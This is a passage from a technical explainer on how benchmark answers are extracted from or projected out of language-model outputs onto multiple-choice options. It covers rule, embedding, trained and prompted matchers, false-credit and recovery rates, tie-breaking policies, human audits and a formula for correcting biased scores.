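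The researchers compared this rule with small neural networks of the BERT type, which read a reply and one option together and estimate the probability that they match. They trained the networks on about 35,000 examples, made mostly by inserting the options of a psychological questionnaire into sentences such as "The evidence strongly supports …". The test sets were real replies from language models, labelled by people:

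| Source of the questions | Replies | Replies with no single valid option | Accuracy of the main network | Best accuracy after changes to its training or base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological questionnaire | 1,068 | 10% | 90% | 96% |
| ARC | 481 | 3% | 83% | 88% |
| MMLU-Pro | 498 | 22% | 65% | 73% |

The word rule equalled or beat the best of these results on every test set, with no training and much less computing time. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), an earlier paper on psychological questionnaires, reported a similar result with 484 hand-labelled replies.

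The networks had plenty of training examples, so Stroligo and colleagues suspect a fundamental limit in the networks. But those examples came from a single questionnaire, which may explain why the networks did worse on science questions. People can also reasonably disagree about whether the reply "(3)" matches the option "3. sometimes", and more lenient labels might favour the networks.

The study was designed for questionnaires, and even its ARC and MMLU-Pro replies came from models that had seen the options and been told to use them. Its task was therefore extraction, where replies often copy words from the options. In projection, the tested model has no options to copy from, and the word-overlap rule that Yan and colleagues tried lowered Phi-4's score on GPQA Diamond by 17 points.

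### Matching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For an answer with vector **u** and an option with vector **v**, the usual measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The matcher picks the option with the highest value. *ABCD* uses this method with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Matching all the answers to CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, took under three seconds.

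*ABCD* mainly aims to stop option letters from influencing the answer. It replaces A, B, C and D with identical dashes and asks the tested model to repeat its chosen option word for word. The researchers moved the correct option to each position in turn and measured how much accuracy varied. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, the variance with dashes was on average about a third of the variance with letters. It fell to 0.33 of the original on ARC and 0.49 on GPQA, but barely changed on MMLU-Pro (0.99).

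These results are weak evidence of how well embeddings recognise a paraphrase, because the models were told to copy the option and exact text matching might have worked for most answers. The researchers tried several embedding models and similarity measures on CommonsenseQA and found little difference. They attribute the greater stability to the procedure as a whole.

Matching is harder when the patterns fail to find an answer and the program instead compares the last sentence of the output with the options. This was rare for most models on MMLU-Pro, but it happened in 17.1% of outputs from one DeepSeek model and 9.8% from another. If the last sentence were "This rules out sensory neurons", the most similar option would probably be the one the model had just rejected.

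### Trained extractors and prompted models

A trained extractor learns from labelled outputs how models state their answers. For *My Answer is C*, researchers labelled 2,070 replies from five models and trained a classifier on them. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used 26,900 outputs for training. GPT-4 labelled each output twice with different prompts, and people relabelled the mathematics questions and any output whose two labels differed.

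xFinder receives the question, the output, the type of answer and the possible answers. Its definition of a valid answer has three parts:

- The output must contain a sentence that gives the final answer. It can state the option directly, put it after words such as "The final answer is", or turn the question into a statement.
- If several sentences qualify and the output contains step-by-step reasoning, the answer is the single qualifying sentence after the reasoning.
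- If no single sentence qualifies, xFinder should return "[No valid answer]".

On 11 tasks not used in training, the smallest xFinder model, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, compared with 74.38% for the patterns in the best evaluation program. xFinder judged whether answers were correct with 97.61% accuracy, while GPT-4 as a judge reached 84.2%. Judgments can be more accurate than extraction because some extraction errors don't change the score. If the key is A and the model answered B, an extractor that returns C still marks the output wrong.

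Evaluators can also prompt a general model to do the matching without training it. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) tested models on questions whose two options might both be wrong. It used patterns to match simple replies and GPT-4-Turbo to assign the rest to A, B or a third letter for replies that fitted neither option. The default prompt in the survey program qstn gives the matching model the question, the options and the reply.

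The question can help with matching. A reply such as "the second one you mentioned" or "yes, usually" may be impossible to interpret without it, and xFinder needs the question to recognise a reply that turns it into a statement. But a matcher that has both the question and the options has enough information to answer the question itself.

### A trace that names several things

Yan and colleagues give two examples of how a prompted projector behaves when it doesn't have the question and is told not to solve it. The first is the ARC-Challenge question about what is not part of an atom. The keyed answer was isotope, but Phi-4's trace gave a molecule, ion, nucleus, quark or photon.

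The projector, also Phi-4, went through the options one by one. It rejected the proton and the electron because the trace called them parts of the atom. It noted that isotopes are not a fundamental part of an atom's structure, but also that the trace never mentioned them. It picked the nucleus, which the trace had named.

The projector therefore had enough knowledge to favour the keyed answer, but it still chose the nucleus, the trace's answer. A program that searched the trace's final answer for words from the options would also have chosen the nucleus.

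The projector's instruction to match key ideas could also support a different choice. The trace excluded ions because they are atoms or molecules with a changed number of electrons. An isotope is also a kind of atom, so the same reasoning would exclude it. The trace also contradicts itself by calling the nucleus part of an atom at one point and listing it in the closing sentence as something that is not. A projector that gave more weight to the reasoning than to the final list might have chosen isotope and given the model credit, even though the model's stated conclusion was partly wrong.

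### Two formulas for the same process

In the second example, a GPQA question about noise in a quantum system, Phi-4 as the projector chose an option whose weights don't add up to 1. Another option is mathematically equivalent to the answer in the reasoning trace if that option's noise parameter can be scaled differently.

The trace by Qwen 2.5-7B describes a process that leaves a quantum state unchanged with some probability and otherwise applies one of three errors, all equally likely. A parameter *p* sets the strength of the noise. With numbers put in, the formulas compare as follows:

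| Formula | Probability of no change | Probability of each error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, *p* = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Option chosen by the projector, *p* = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The other option, *p* = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.133 | 1.00 |
| The other option, *p* = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The chosen option is not a possible process for any *p* above zero, although it looks closest because three of its four weights equal those in the trace. The projector's output described the difference in the fourth weight as a slight discrepancy. The other option differs from the trace in all four weights when *p* is the same, but it gives exactly the trace's result when its *p* is three-quarters as large, because the total probability of an error is 3*p*/4 in the trace and *p* in that option.

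The two formulas count as the same answer only if the question leaves the meaning of *p* open. If the question fixes it, none of the four options matches the trace. If *p* is only a label for the strength of the noise, the other option is right, and it is presumably the keyed answer, since the remaining two don't describe a possible process either. In that case, the projector caused a correct trace to be marked wrong, which lowers the recovery rate *s*.

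A symbolic algebra program could check whether two formulas are equal and whether the weights add up to 1. It could also search for a change of scale that makes the formulas agree, but someone would have to decide whether the question allows rescaling. The projector had little basis for deciding this because it had no access to the question.

When Qwen had the options from the start, it began with the same correct formula, then changed the weights without justification and arrived at the rescaled option. If that option is the keyed answer, Qwen earned credit on the ordinary test for an invalid derivation and received no credit under projection, where its derivation was valid.

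### Outputs with no single answer

In both examples the trace reached a conclusion. A clearer way to find out whether a matcher reads or solves is to give it outputs that don't state one usable answer. Molfese and colleagues did this with a test set called MMLU-Adversarial. They gave xFinder-Llama, the larger xFinder model, 1,000 outputs of each of two kinds:

| Kind of output | Flagged as invalid | Given a letter anyway |
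|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| The output gives several answers | 10.9% | 89.1% |

The first result depends partly on how a valid answer is defined. Yu and colleagues trained xFinder to take the answer that follows the reasoning, so it is designed to return B when the reasoning supports A but the last line says B. Molfese and colleagues count such an output as invalid because a person can't tell which one is the model's answer. The second result is harder to excuse because an output that ends with two answers has no single final answer, so it should be invalid under xFinder's own definition as well.

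The researchers also tested outputs that stated no answer at all. They report two measures:

- The assignment rate is the share of these outputs to which xFinder nevertheless gave a letter. It should be zero.
- The relative accuracy is the share of the assigned letters that were the keyed answer. Random letters would give about 25% on MMLU.

One published result had an assignment rate of 5.8% and a relative accuracy of 89.9%. At these rates, xFinder would assign a letter to 58 of 1,000 such outputs, and about 52 of those letters would be correct, so about 5.2% of the outputs would receive false credit.

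Random guessing can't explain a relative accuracy of nearly 90%. xFinder's input included the question and the options, so it may have worked out the answers itself. But an output can also point clearly to one option without stating it, for example by ruling out the other three. If xFinder assigned a letter only in such cases, it would do so rarely and would usually be right. The low assignment rate fits this second explanation quite well, but the two measures can't distinguish it from the first.

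These tests use outputs chosen to be difficult, so their error rates don't apply to an ordinary run. In the hand-labelled samples described earlier, between 2% and 12% of outputs had no valid answer, depending on the prompt, and xFinder agreed closely with human readers overall. The errors matter most for weak models and tight token limits, which produce more difficult outputs.

### How much could the matcher's own knowledge add?

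Suppose that a projector follows the trace on most questions but answers a share *λ* of them from its own knowledge, with accuracy *k*. If those questions are a random sample, then

score = (1 − *λ*) · *m* + *λ* · *k*,

where *m* is the score that the same traces would get from a projector that only matched. As an invented example, take two models with true matching scores of 30% and 50%, and a projector that answers a fifth of the questions itself with 60% accuracy. The scores become 36% and 52%. Both go up, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 16.

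The weaker model would probably gain even more in practice. A projector is more likely to use its own knowledge when a trace is confused or incomplete, and weak models write more traces like that. The gain also depends on the benchmark, because a projector can add more correct answers when it can solve more of the questions itself. Phi-4 scored 95.7% on ARC-Challenge and 58.1% on GPQA Diamond in the ordinary test, so if it uses its own knowledge as a projector, it could raise weak models' scores much more on ARC-Challenge.

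Several results from Yan and colleagues suggest that their projectors mostly did follow the traces:

- Llama 3.1-8B scored only 23.7% on GPQA Main in the ordinary test. As a projector, it picked the keyed answer for 95.8% of the same questions when the trace was an expert's explanation. It could not have solved that many itself.
- Phi-4 scored 90.8% on ARC-Challenge when it projected its own traces, 4.9 points below its ordinary score. If it had solved the questions again once it saw the options, it should have recovered most of that difference.
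- For Gemma's traces on GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 gave a slightly lower score than the word-overlap rule, which has no scientific knowledge to add.

The projector's own knowledge could still have a smaller effect. A projector that faithfully follows an expert's clear, correct explanation might solve the question itself when a trace is muddled. Llama scored 7.3 points higher on ARC-Challenge when Phi-4 did the projection than when Llama did its own, and Phi-4's knowledge could account for some of that gain.

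Leakage should matter less when a model projects its own traces, because it has little new knowledge to add. Yan and colleagues also tested a second call in which the model received the question, the options and its first response, and was told to solve the problem again with its own analysis. Compared with the ordinary test, scores on the two GPQA sets changed by between −4.9 and +1.6 points, and most fell. A second attempt by the same model rarely helped, so the larger risk comes from a strong projector reading a weak model's traces.

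### What hiding the question can and cannot prevent

Withholding the question is the stronger of Yan and colleagues' two protections because, unlike telling the projector not to solve the question, it doesn't depend on the projector following an instruction. It is still incomplete because a trace often reveals the question, as the one about the atom did.

The options can also give away the answer by themselves. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger showed that language models can often pick the keyed answer when they see only the options. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber return to the problem in a 2025 paper on the flaws of multiple-choice tests, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*

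The water-heating example, with options of 42, 126, 168 and 252 kJ, shows how this can happen. Test writers often create wrong options by making one mistake in the correct calculation, and here 126 is connected to all the others. It is half of 252, which results from using a whole kilogram of water instead of half a kilogram, and it is the difference between 168 and 42, the heat needed to warm the water by 80 and 20 degrees. Someone who had never seen the question could guess that 126 was the answer.

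A projector could use the same clues even without the question. These clues should make little difference when the trace is clear. But when the trace fits no option well, the projector still has to choose one, and a slight bias toward the option that looks right would raise the false-credit rate *g* above chance.

An evaluator can measure this leak by running the projector with the options and an empty trace. With four options, the projector should score about 25% if the options reveal nothing, and a higher score shows how much they reveal. The evaluator could also pair each set of options with a trace that clearly argues for a wrong answer and count how often the projector returns the keyed answer. Yan and colleagues report neither test, so the size of the leak in their scores is unknown.

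Hiding the question also makes matching harder because it removes details the projector may need, such as the required unit or whether a symbol like *p* has a fixed meaning. An evaluator could supply those details separately, for example by adding "answer in kilojoules" to the options, without giving the projector the whole problem to solve.

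## What happens when no option fits or several fit equally well?

A trace can reach a clear conclusion that matches none of the options or fits two of them equally well. The evaluator can then force a choice, label the trace as having no valid answer, or label it as ambiguous.

Forcing a choice when no option fits can turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Molfese and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Redux in which two people each pick an integer from 1 to 10, and the task is to find the probability that neither number is the square of the other. The options are 0.64, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.95. A model calculated 0.91 and wrote that none of the choices matched. The correct answer is 0.95, because 5 of the 100 possible pairs consist of a number and its square. Human annotators label such outputs "[No valid answer]", which earns no credit. A projector that had to pick the nearest option would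 choose 0.95, and the model would get full credit for a wrong calculation.

### How common are these traces?

No study appears to have published how often traces on GPQA match no option or several. Yan and colleagues required their projector to choose an option every time, so their results don't include this count.

The closest evidence is about the questions rather than the traces. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked two annotators which GPQA Diamond questions were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Both approved 126 of the 198 questions, so up to 72 (36%) may allow good answers that are not on the list. The share of traces that match no option could be lower or higher, because a model may still give the keyed answer to a vague question, and a wrong answer to a precise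 question may match none of the options.

Molfese and colleagues' annotators examined MMLU-Redux outputs from small models that were given the options. Of the 250 outputs from the reasoning prompt, 7 named a nonexistent option, said that no option fitted or didn't address the question. Another 11, mentioned earlier, gave conflicting answers.

These outputs are probably more common when the options are hidden. Chandak and colleagues observed that models given a multiple-choice question usually try to solve it directly first. If the result matches no option, they try again or check the options one by one. A model that can't see the options can't catch errors this way.

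### Force a choice or apply a label?

Yan and colleagues force a choice and break ties alphabetically. Yu and colleagues instead tell xFinder to return "[No valid answer]" if the output switches between answers without settling on one, or gives one that is not on the list.

*Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) uses an "ambiguous" label on a test of 504 four-option questions. The extraction program first looks for an explicit statement such as "The correct answer is B". If it finds none, it counts the standalone letters from A to D and takes the most frequent. If there is a tie or no letter, it labels the output ambiguous and marks it wrong. The researchers then check the ambiguous outputs by hand for a definite answer. Because one label covers both tied and missing answers, its total doesn't show how often each occurred.

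| Policy | No option fits | Several options fit | Effect on the false-credit rate *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | nearest option | one of the tied options | raises *g* whenever a wrong trace lands on the key |
| "No valid answer" | no credit | no credit | adds nothing to *g* if the matcher applies the label correctly |
| "Ambiguous" | no credit | no credit, unless one letter is more frequent or a person finds an answer | adds to *g* only when the letter count picks the key by accident |

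The size of the effect depends on *u*, the share of wrong traces that fit no option, and *c*, the share of those that a forced choice assigns to the keyed answer. Forced choice raises *g* by *u* · *c* compared with a correctly applied label. If a fifth of wrong traces fit no option and a quarter of those are assigned to the keyed answer, *g* rises by 0.05. A model with 60 wrong traces in 100 then gains three points, while a model with 20 gains one. The value of *c* can exceed a quarter if many wrong numbers are close to the keyed answer or if the projector uses its own knowledge.

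A label can also reduce the recovery rate *s*. If a correct trace uses unfamiliar wording, an uncertain projector may still pick the right option when it has to choose one, but it may output the label instead when one is available.

Another approach is to keep the forced letter but subtract points when it is wrong. *Negative marking*, one of the schemes that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows from school testing, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong answer, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, a random guess earns ¼ · 1 − ¾ · ⅓ = 0 points on average. Applied to projection, this would cancel the average gain from letters assigned at random, but not the gain from near misses, which match the answer key more often than chance.

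### Do models use the label?

A "no valid answer" label lowers false credit only if the matcher applies it. The larger xFinder model rarely applied it to outputs with several answers, and the smaller one applied it to only 0.9% of them.

Molfese and colleagues' test outputs that stated no answer amount to a tie between all the options. One kind said that a correct option existed and was easy to identify, but never named it. Another consisted of "The correct option is:" followed by the whole list. On ARC, the results were:

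| Output | xFinder model | Given a letter | Share of those letters that were correct | Outputs that received false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that one option is correct | larger | 67.6% | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| Says that one option is correct | smaller | 42.4% | 27.2% | 11.5% |
| Lists every option | larger | 13.5% | 89.9% | 12.1% |
| Lists every option | smaller | 96.8% | 23.2% | 22.5% |

The last column is the product of the previous two. On the first kind of output, the larger model gave more than twice the credit expected from random letters, probably because it answered many of the questions itself. The smaller model's letters were correct about as often as random guesses. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a label gives less false credit than forced choice.

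Models that answer questions themselves also tend to pick an option when none is right. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the keyed option from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. The models still picked an option in 9.9% to 52.2% of usable responses. Not knowing the answer explains only some of these errors. GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time even on questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run.

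The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini-3.0-Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had previously solved. When the prompt also said to abstain if no option was valid, the figure fell to 9.1%. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points moved no model's rate by more than 1.5 points. These error rates may not carry over to a projector, which has the easier task of noticing that the trace's answer is missing from the list. But the result suggests telling a projector explicitly that there may be no match.

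### Breaking ties

When several options fit, a forced choice needs a tie-breaking rule. Molfese and colleagues print an output in which a model checked four statements about a cubic function and declared each of them correct in turn. Only A is true. The common rules would treat this output as follows:

| Rule | Letter | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First in alphabetical order | A | yes |
| First mentioned | A | yes |
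| Last mentioned | D | no |
| Most frequent | none, since all four occur equally often in the printed version | depends on the next rule |
| Random | any of the four | 25% on average |

xFinder also returned A. The first two rules agree here because the model went through the options in order. In projection, the tested model has no list to follow, so the order in which it mentions possible answers is its own. Taking the most frequently mentioned option can favour one that the model discussed at length and then rejected.

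If *m* options tie and one of them is the key, a random draw picks the key with probability 1/*m*. If the evaluator has shuffled the options, the alphabetical rule picks the key equally often on average, because each tied option is equally likely to come first. If the key is not among the tied options, the answer is scored as wrong under either rule.

With a fixed order, the result of the alphabetical rule depends on where the key is. Take a two-way tie on a four-option question, where the key is equally likely to tie with any of the other three options:

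| Position of the key | Chance that the alphabetical rule picks it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 |
| D | 0 |

These chances average one half, so a fixed order gives the same score on average as a random draw if the keys are spread evenly over the letters and ties are equally common at each position. Otherwise, a fixed order can change the score. If 3% of questions produce two-way ties that include the key, and the key always comes first, the alphabetical rule adds 3 points to the score, compared with an average of 1.5 for a random draw. If the key always comes second, the rule adds nothing, and the score is 1.5 points lower than with a random draw. On GPQA Diamond, 3% is about six questions, and 1.5 points is about three.

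Yan and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem. In both multiple-choice examples they print, the options appear in a different order at projection than in the ordinary test, which suggests they shuffled them. If the same shuffled list is used for every model's traces, the alphabetical rule also has an advantage over a random draw, because it breaks the same tie the same way for every model. Separate random draws on six two-way ties would add noise of about 0.6 points (one standard deviation) to each model's GPQA Diamond score.

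Ties can affect both rates in the accounting identity. If ties are broken at random, a correct trace that fits the key and one other option equally well gets credit half the time, which lowers *s*. A wrong trace can also tie with the key, which raises *g*. In the water-heating question, an answer of 147 kJ is halfway between the keyed 126 and the wrong 168, so it would get credit half the time.

A model could also name several answers on purpose. If it lists *m* candidates and one is correct, a random draw among the matching options limits its expected credit to 1/*m*. Chandak and colleagues' method has no such limit, because the matching model compares the response only with the correct answer. A lenient matcher might accept a response that lists the correct answer alongside three others. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this.

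### When "None of the other choices" is correct

Yan and colleagues ran an experiment that gives some indirect evidence about traces that match nothing. They replaced the correct option in GPQA Diamond questions with "None of the other choices", which then became the keyed answer. The tested models never saw the options, so the replacement could not affect their reasoning, and any change in score should come from the projection. With Phi-4 as the projector, the scores were:

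| Model that wrote the traces | Original options | "None of the other choices" as the key | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.83% | 37.37% | +9 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 31.82% | 37.37% | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 34.85% | 41.41% | +13 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.92% | 41.92% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 44.95% | 43.43% | −3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 51.52% | 45.96% | −11 |

The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 19.7 points to 8.6. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the questions getting harder, but that doesn't explain why three models' scores rose.

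A more likely explanation, inferred only from the scores, is that the projector assigned wrong traces to the new option. If a trace reaches a wrong answer that matches none of the three remaining options, "None of the other choices" is an accurate match, and the trace gets credit. Weaker models can gain more from this because they write more wrong traces. Stronger models write more correct traces, which lose credit if the projector doesn't choose the new option when the correct answer is missing from the list. It may have chosen that option too rarely because its standard instructions forbid it to state that none of the options match.

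The accounting identity allows a rough test of this explanation. If we treat each model's score with the original options as its free-response accuracy *a*, and assume that Phi-4 applied the same two rates to every model's traces after the replacement, a recovery rate of 0.66 and a false-credit rate of 0.25 reproduce all six new scores to within 2.1 points. At these rates, the score of a model with about 42% accuracy should stay the same, as it did for Qwen 2.5-14B, at 41.92%. The fit is encouraging, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match only six scores, and the original scores already contain some false credit.

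Phi-4 could also produce a similar pattern by answering the question itself. It could have ruled out the three remaining options and picked the new one regardless of the trace, which would also help weak models most. The choice of projector mattered, because when the models projected their own traces, only Qwen 2.5-7B gained from the replacement, by 1.5 points, and the other five lost between 3.5 and 6.1 points. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to mark which traces were wrong and check whether those Phi-4 assigned to "None of the other choices" matched none of the remaining options.

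## How can an extraction procedure be checked and its errors corrected?

A score can't show how often a procedure misreads outputs, because correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers given credit can cancel out. To find the error rates, an evaluator can compare the procedure's readings with people's readings of a sample of real outputs, or test it on texts that are correct by design, such as an expert's own solution. A short formula then uses these rates to remove the errors' average effect from the score.

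### Agreement with human readers

To compare extraction methods with human readers, Molfese and colleagues sampled 1,000 MMLU-Redux outputs from their small models, 250 for each of four prompts. Four PhD students read 400 outputs each, including 200 that all four read. They saw the question, the options and the output, but not the keyed answer or the model's name, and recorded either a letter or "[No valid answer]" for each output. Hiding the key was sensible because a reader who knows that the answer is B may be more inclined to find a B in an unclear output.

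The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which two readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the four letters are equally common and nearly every output gets one, *p*ₑ is about 0.25. A rule that matches the human label on 88.2% of outputs then has a kappa of (0.882 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.843. The table multiplies kappa by 100. Its last column shows how well the four people agreed with each other.

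| Prompt | Regex patterns | First-token probabilities | xFinder-Llama | xFinder-Qwen | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line only | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Free answer | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer line | 84.3 | – | 89.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 |

The patterns and both xFinder models did worst when the tested models reasoned in writing, even though that prompt also required an answer line. The researchers did not test first-token probabilities with that prompt. Under the same assumption about chance, the patterns' answers differed from the human label on about 12% of the reasoning outputs, compared with under 2% when the prompt asked for the answer line alone. xFinder-Llama's answers differed on about 8% of the reasoning outputs, mostly because it assigned a letter where people saw no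 valid answer, as it also did on deliberately contradictory outputs.

Kappa doesn't measure how these errors affect the score. If a person reads B and the rule returns C, the score changes only when B or C is the keyed answer. To get the recovery rate *s* and the false-credit rate *g*, an evaluator has to sort the labelled outputs by whether the human reading matches the key, then calculate the share of each group that the rule credits. The results are also a poor guide to current reasoning models, whose traces can be far longer than the 512 tokens allowed here.

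### Audits that miss false credit

Some audits cover only the outputs that a procedure marked wrong. In their chatbot comparison, Wang, Baumann and colleagues took the lowest-scoring run for each combination of model, benchmark and means of access. They read every answer that the procedure had marked incorrect or failed to extract, except on one free-text benchmark, where they read a random sample.

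This is an efficient way to find correct answers that were marked wrong. But on the multiple-choice tests, nobody read the answers marked correct, so the audit could not find wrong answers that had received credit. The 98.7% agreement mentioned earlier is therefore not an estimate of the procedure's overall accuracy.

*Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning benchmark, has a useful error table with a similar gap, since it doesn't report wrong answers that the program marked correct. For each model, the table gives the share of empty outputs, of outputs with no extractable letter, and of correct answers marked wrong. Llama 3.2-3B gave no extractable letter in 3.56% of cases, and Llama 3.1-8B lost credit for a correct answer in 1.27%. For GPT-5 Chat, the figures were 0.04% and zero.

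That omission probably matters little for ordinary extraction. A wrong answer gets credit only if the rule extracts the wrong letter and that letter happens to be the keyed one, which would occur a third of the time if extraction errors were random and there were four options. In projection, a wrong trace can get credit without any extraction error, because the keyed option may be the closest one.

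### Giving the projector correct explanations

GPQA includes an explanation of each answer by the question's expert annotators. Yan and colleagues used these explanations in place of model-written traces and asked six models to project them onto the options. They also asked the same models to judge whether each explanation was correct, first without the keyed answer and then with it. On GPQA Diamond, the models chose the keyed option or accepted the explanation at these rates:

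| Model | Judge without the answer | Judge with the answer | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.7% | 64.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 57.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 44.9% | 68.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 38.9% | 91.9% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 79.8% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 62.1% | 93.9% | 99.5% |

A perfect reader would score 100% in every column. As projectors, the models missed between 1 and 14 of the 198 explanations. As a judge without being given the answer, Llama rejected 81% of them. The instructions may explain part of this difference. The judges had to check whether each step was justified and the reasoning was complete, so they could reject a brief explanation that reached the right conclusion.

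The projectors' test measures only the recovery rate, although Yan and colleagues treat its results as validation of their method. Every explanation in the test is correct, so there are no wrong traces from which to estimate *g*. A judge that accepted everything would score 100% on this test, even though it would also give credit to every wrong trace.

The test probably also overstates the recovery rate, because an expert who knows the options can use the same terms as the keyed option, while a model that never saw them may describe the right answer in different words or units.

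### Measuring false credit

The missing check is to collect wrong traces and count how many the projector assigns to the keyed answer. An evaluator could do this in three steps:

1. Draw traces at random from the tested model's output, without looking at how the projector scored them.
2. Have someone compare each trace's conclusion with the text of the keyed answer and label it correct or wrong. This person should not see the other options or the projector's choice.
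3. Run the projector and count the credited traces in each group.

Labelling GPQA traces takes expertise, but a language model could do much of the labelling. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, when given the reference answer, agreed with human graders on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Using a different model from the projector would be safer, since one model might make the same mistake in both roles.

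Suppose that the check gives these invented results:

| | Credited | Not credited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong traces | 30 | 120 | 150 |

The recovery rate is 49/50, or 0.98, and the false-credit rate is 30/150, or 0.20. An evaluator who read only the credited traces would find that 30 of 79, or 38%, were wrong. Unlike *g*, this percentage depends on how many wrong traces the model writes, so it would change for a stronger or weaker model even if the projector behaved the same way.

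### Correcting the score

The accounting identity from the first section can be rearranged to give the free-response accuracy *a*:

score = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*g* = *g* + *a*·(*s* − *g*),

so

*a* = (score − *g*) / (*s* − *g*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language model judges, with *s* as the true-positive rate and *g* as the false-positive rate. It requires *s* to be larger than *g*.

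If a model scores 45% on GPQA Diamond and the rates are those in the invented check, then

*a* = (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20) ≈ 0.32.

The uncorrected score is 13 points too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which in this notation is *g*/(*g* + 1 − *s*), or 0.20/0.22 = 91% here. The uncorrected score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it.

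Correcting the score makes it less precise. With 198 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/198), or 3.5 points. Dividing by *s* − *g* raises this to 4.5 points, even if the two rates are known exactly. When they come from a separate sample of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong traces, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[score·(1 − score)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²·*g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₀ + *a*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *g*)²,

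where *n* is the number of benchmark questions. For the example, this gives:

| Labelled sample | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rates known exactly | 4.5 points |
| 150 wrong and 50 correct traces | 5.4 points |
| 100 wrong and 100 correct traces | 5.7 points |
| 50 wrong and 50 correct traces | 6.7 points |

With 150 wrong and 50 correct traces, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 43%. Labelling wrong traces is more useful here because *g* is harder to estimate precisely than *s*. An approximate rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests labelling about four wrong traces for every correct one in this case. The paper recommends starting with a small pilot, such as ten of each, to get rough values for the rates.

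For a test as small as GPQA Diamond, an evaluator could instead label all 198 traces and count the correct ones. The correction formula is more useful on large benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, or when the same rates hold for many models.

The result also depends heavily on *g*, which Yan and colleagues did not measure. The next table corrects two of their GPQA Diamond scores, both with Phi-4 as the projector. It takes *s* = 0.985 from the expert-explanation test and tries three values for *g*:

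| Assumed *g* | Gemma 2-9B (scored 31.8%) | Phi-4 (scored 51.5%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3% | 52.3% | 20.0 |
| 0.10 | 24.7% | 46.9% | 22.3 |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 36.1% | 26.8 |

We would expect *g* to be 0.25 if the projector spread wrong traces evenly over the four options. Gemma's corrected accuracy could therefore be from about 9% to 32%, depending on a rate that nobody has published.

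### How well the correction works for model graders

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests the formula on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model responses. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the votes for six models. In each of 100 random splits, the researchers used 10% of the human votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates and the other 90% to test the result. The correction reduced the average error for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

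None of the seven judges examined on this task was accurate enough for the correction to give a more precise estimate than directly averaging the same number of human labels. The correction did better on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to peer review, where a model classified pairs of review comments as similar or not. In a labelled sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the intervals, the researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times and redrew both rates each time. The labelled sample contained no pairs of comments from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the rates also held for those pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

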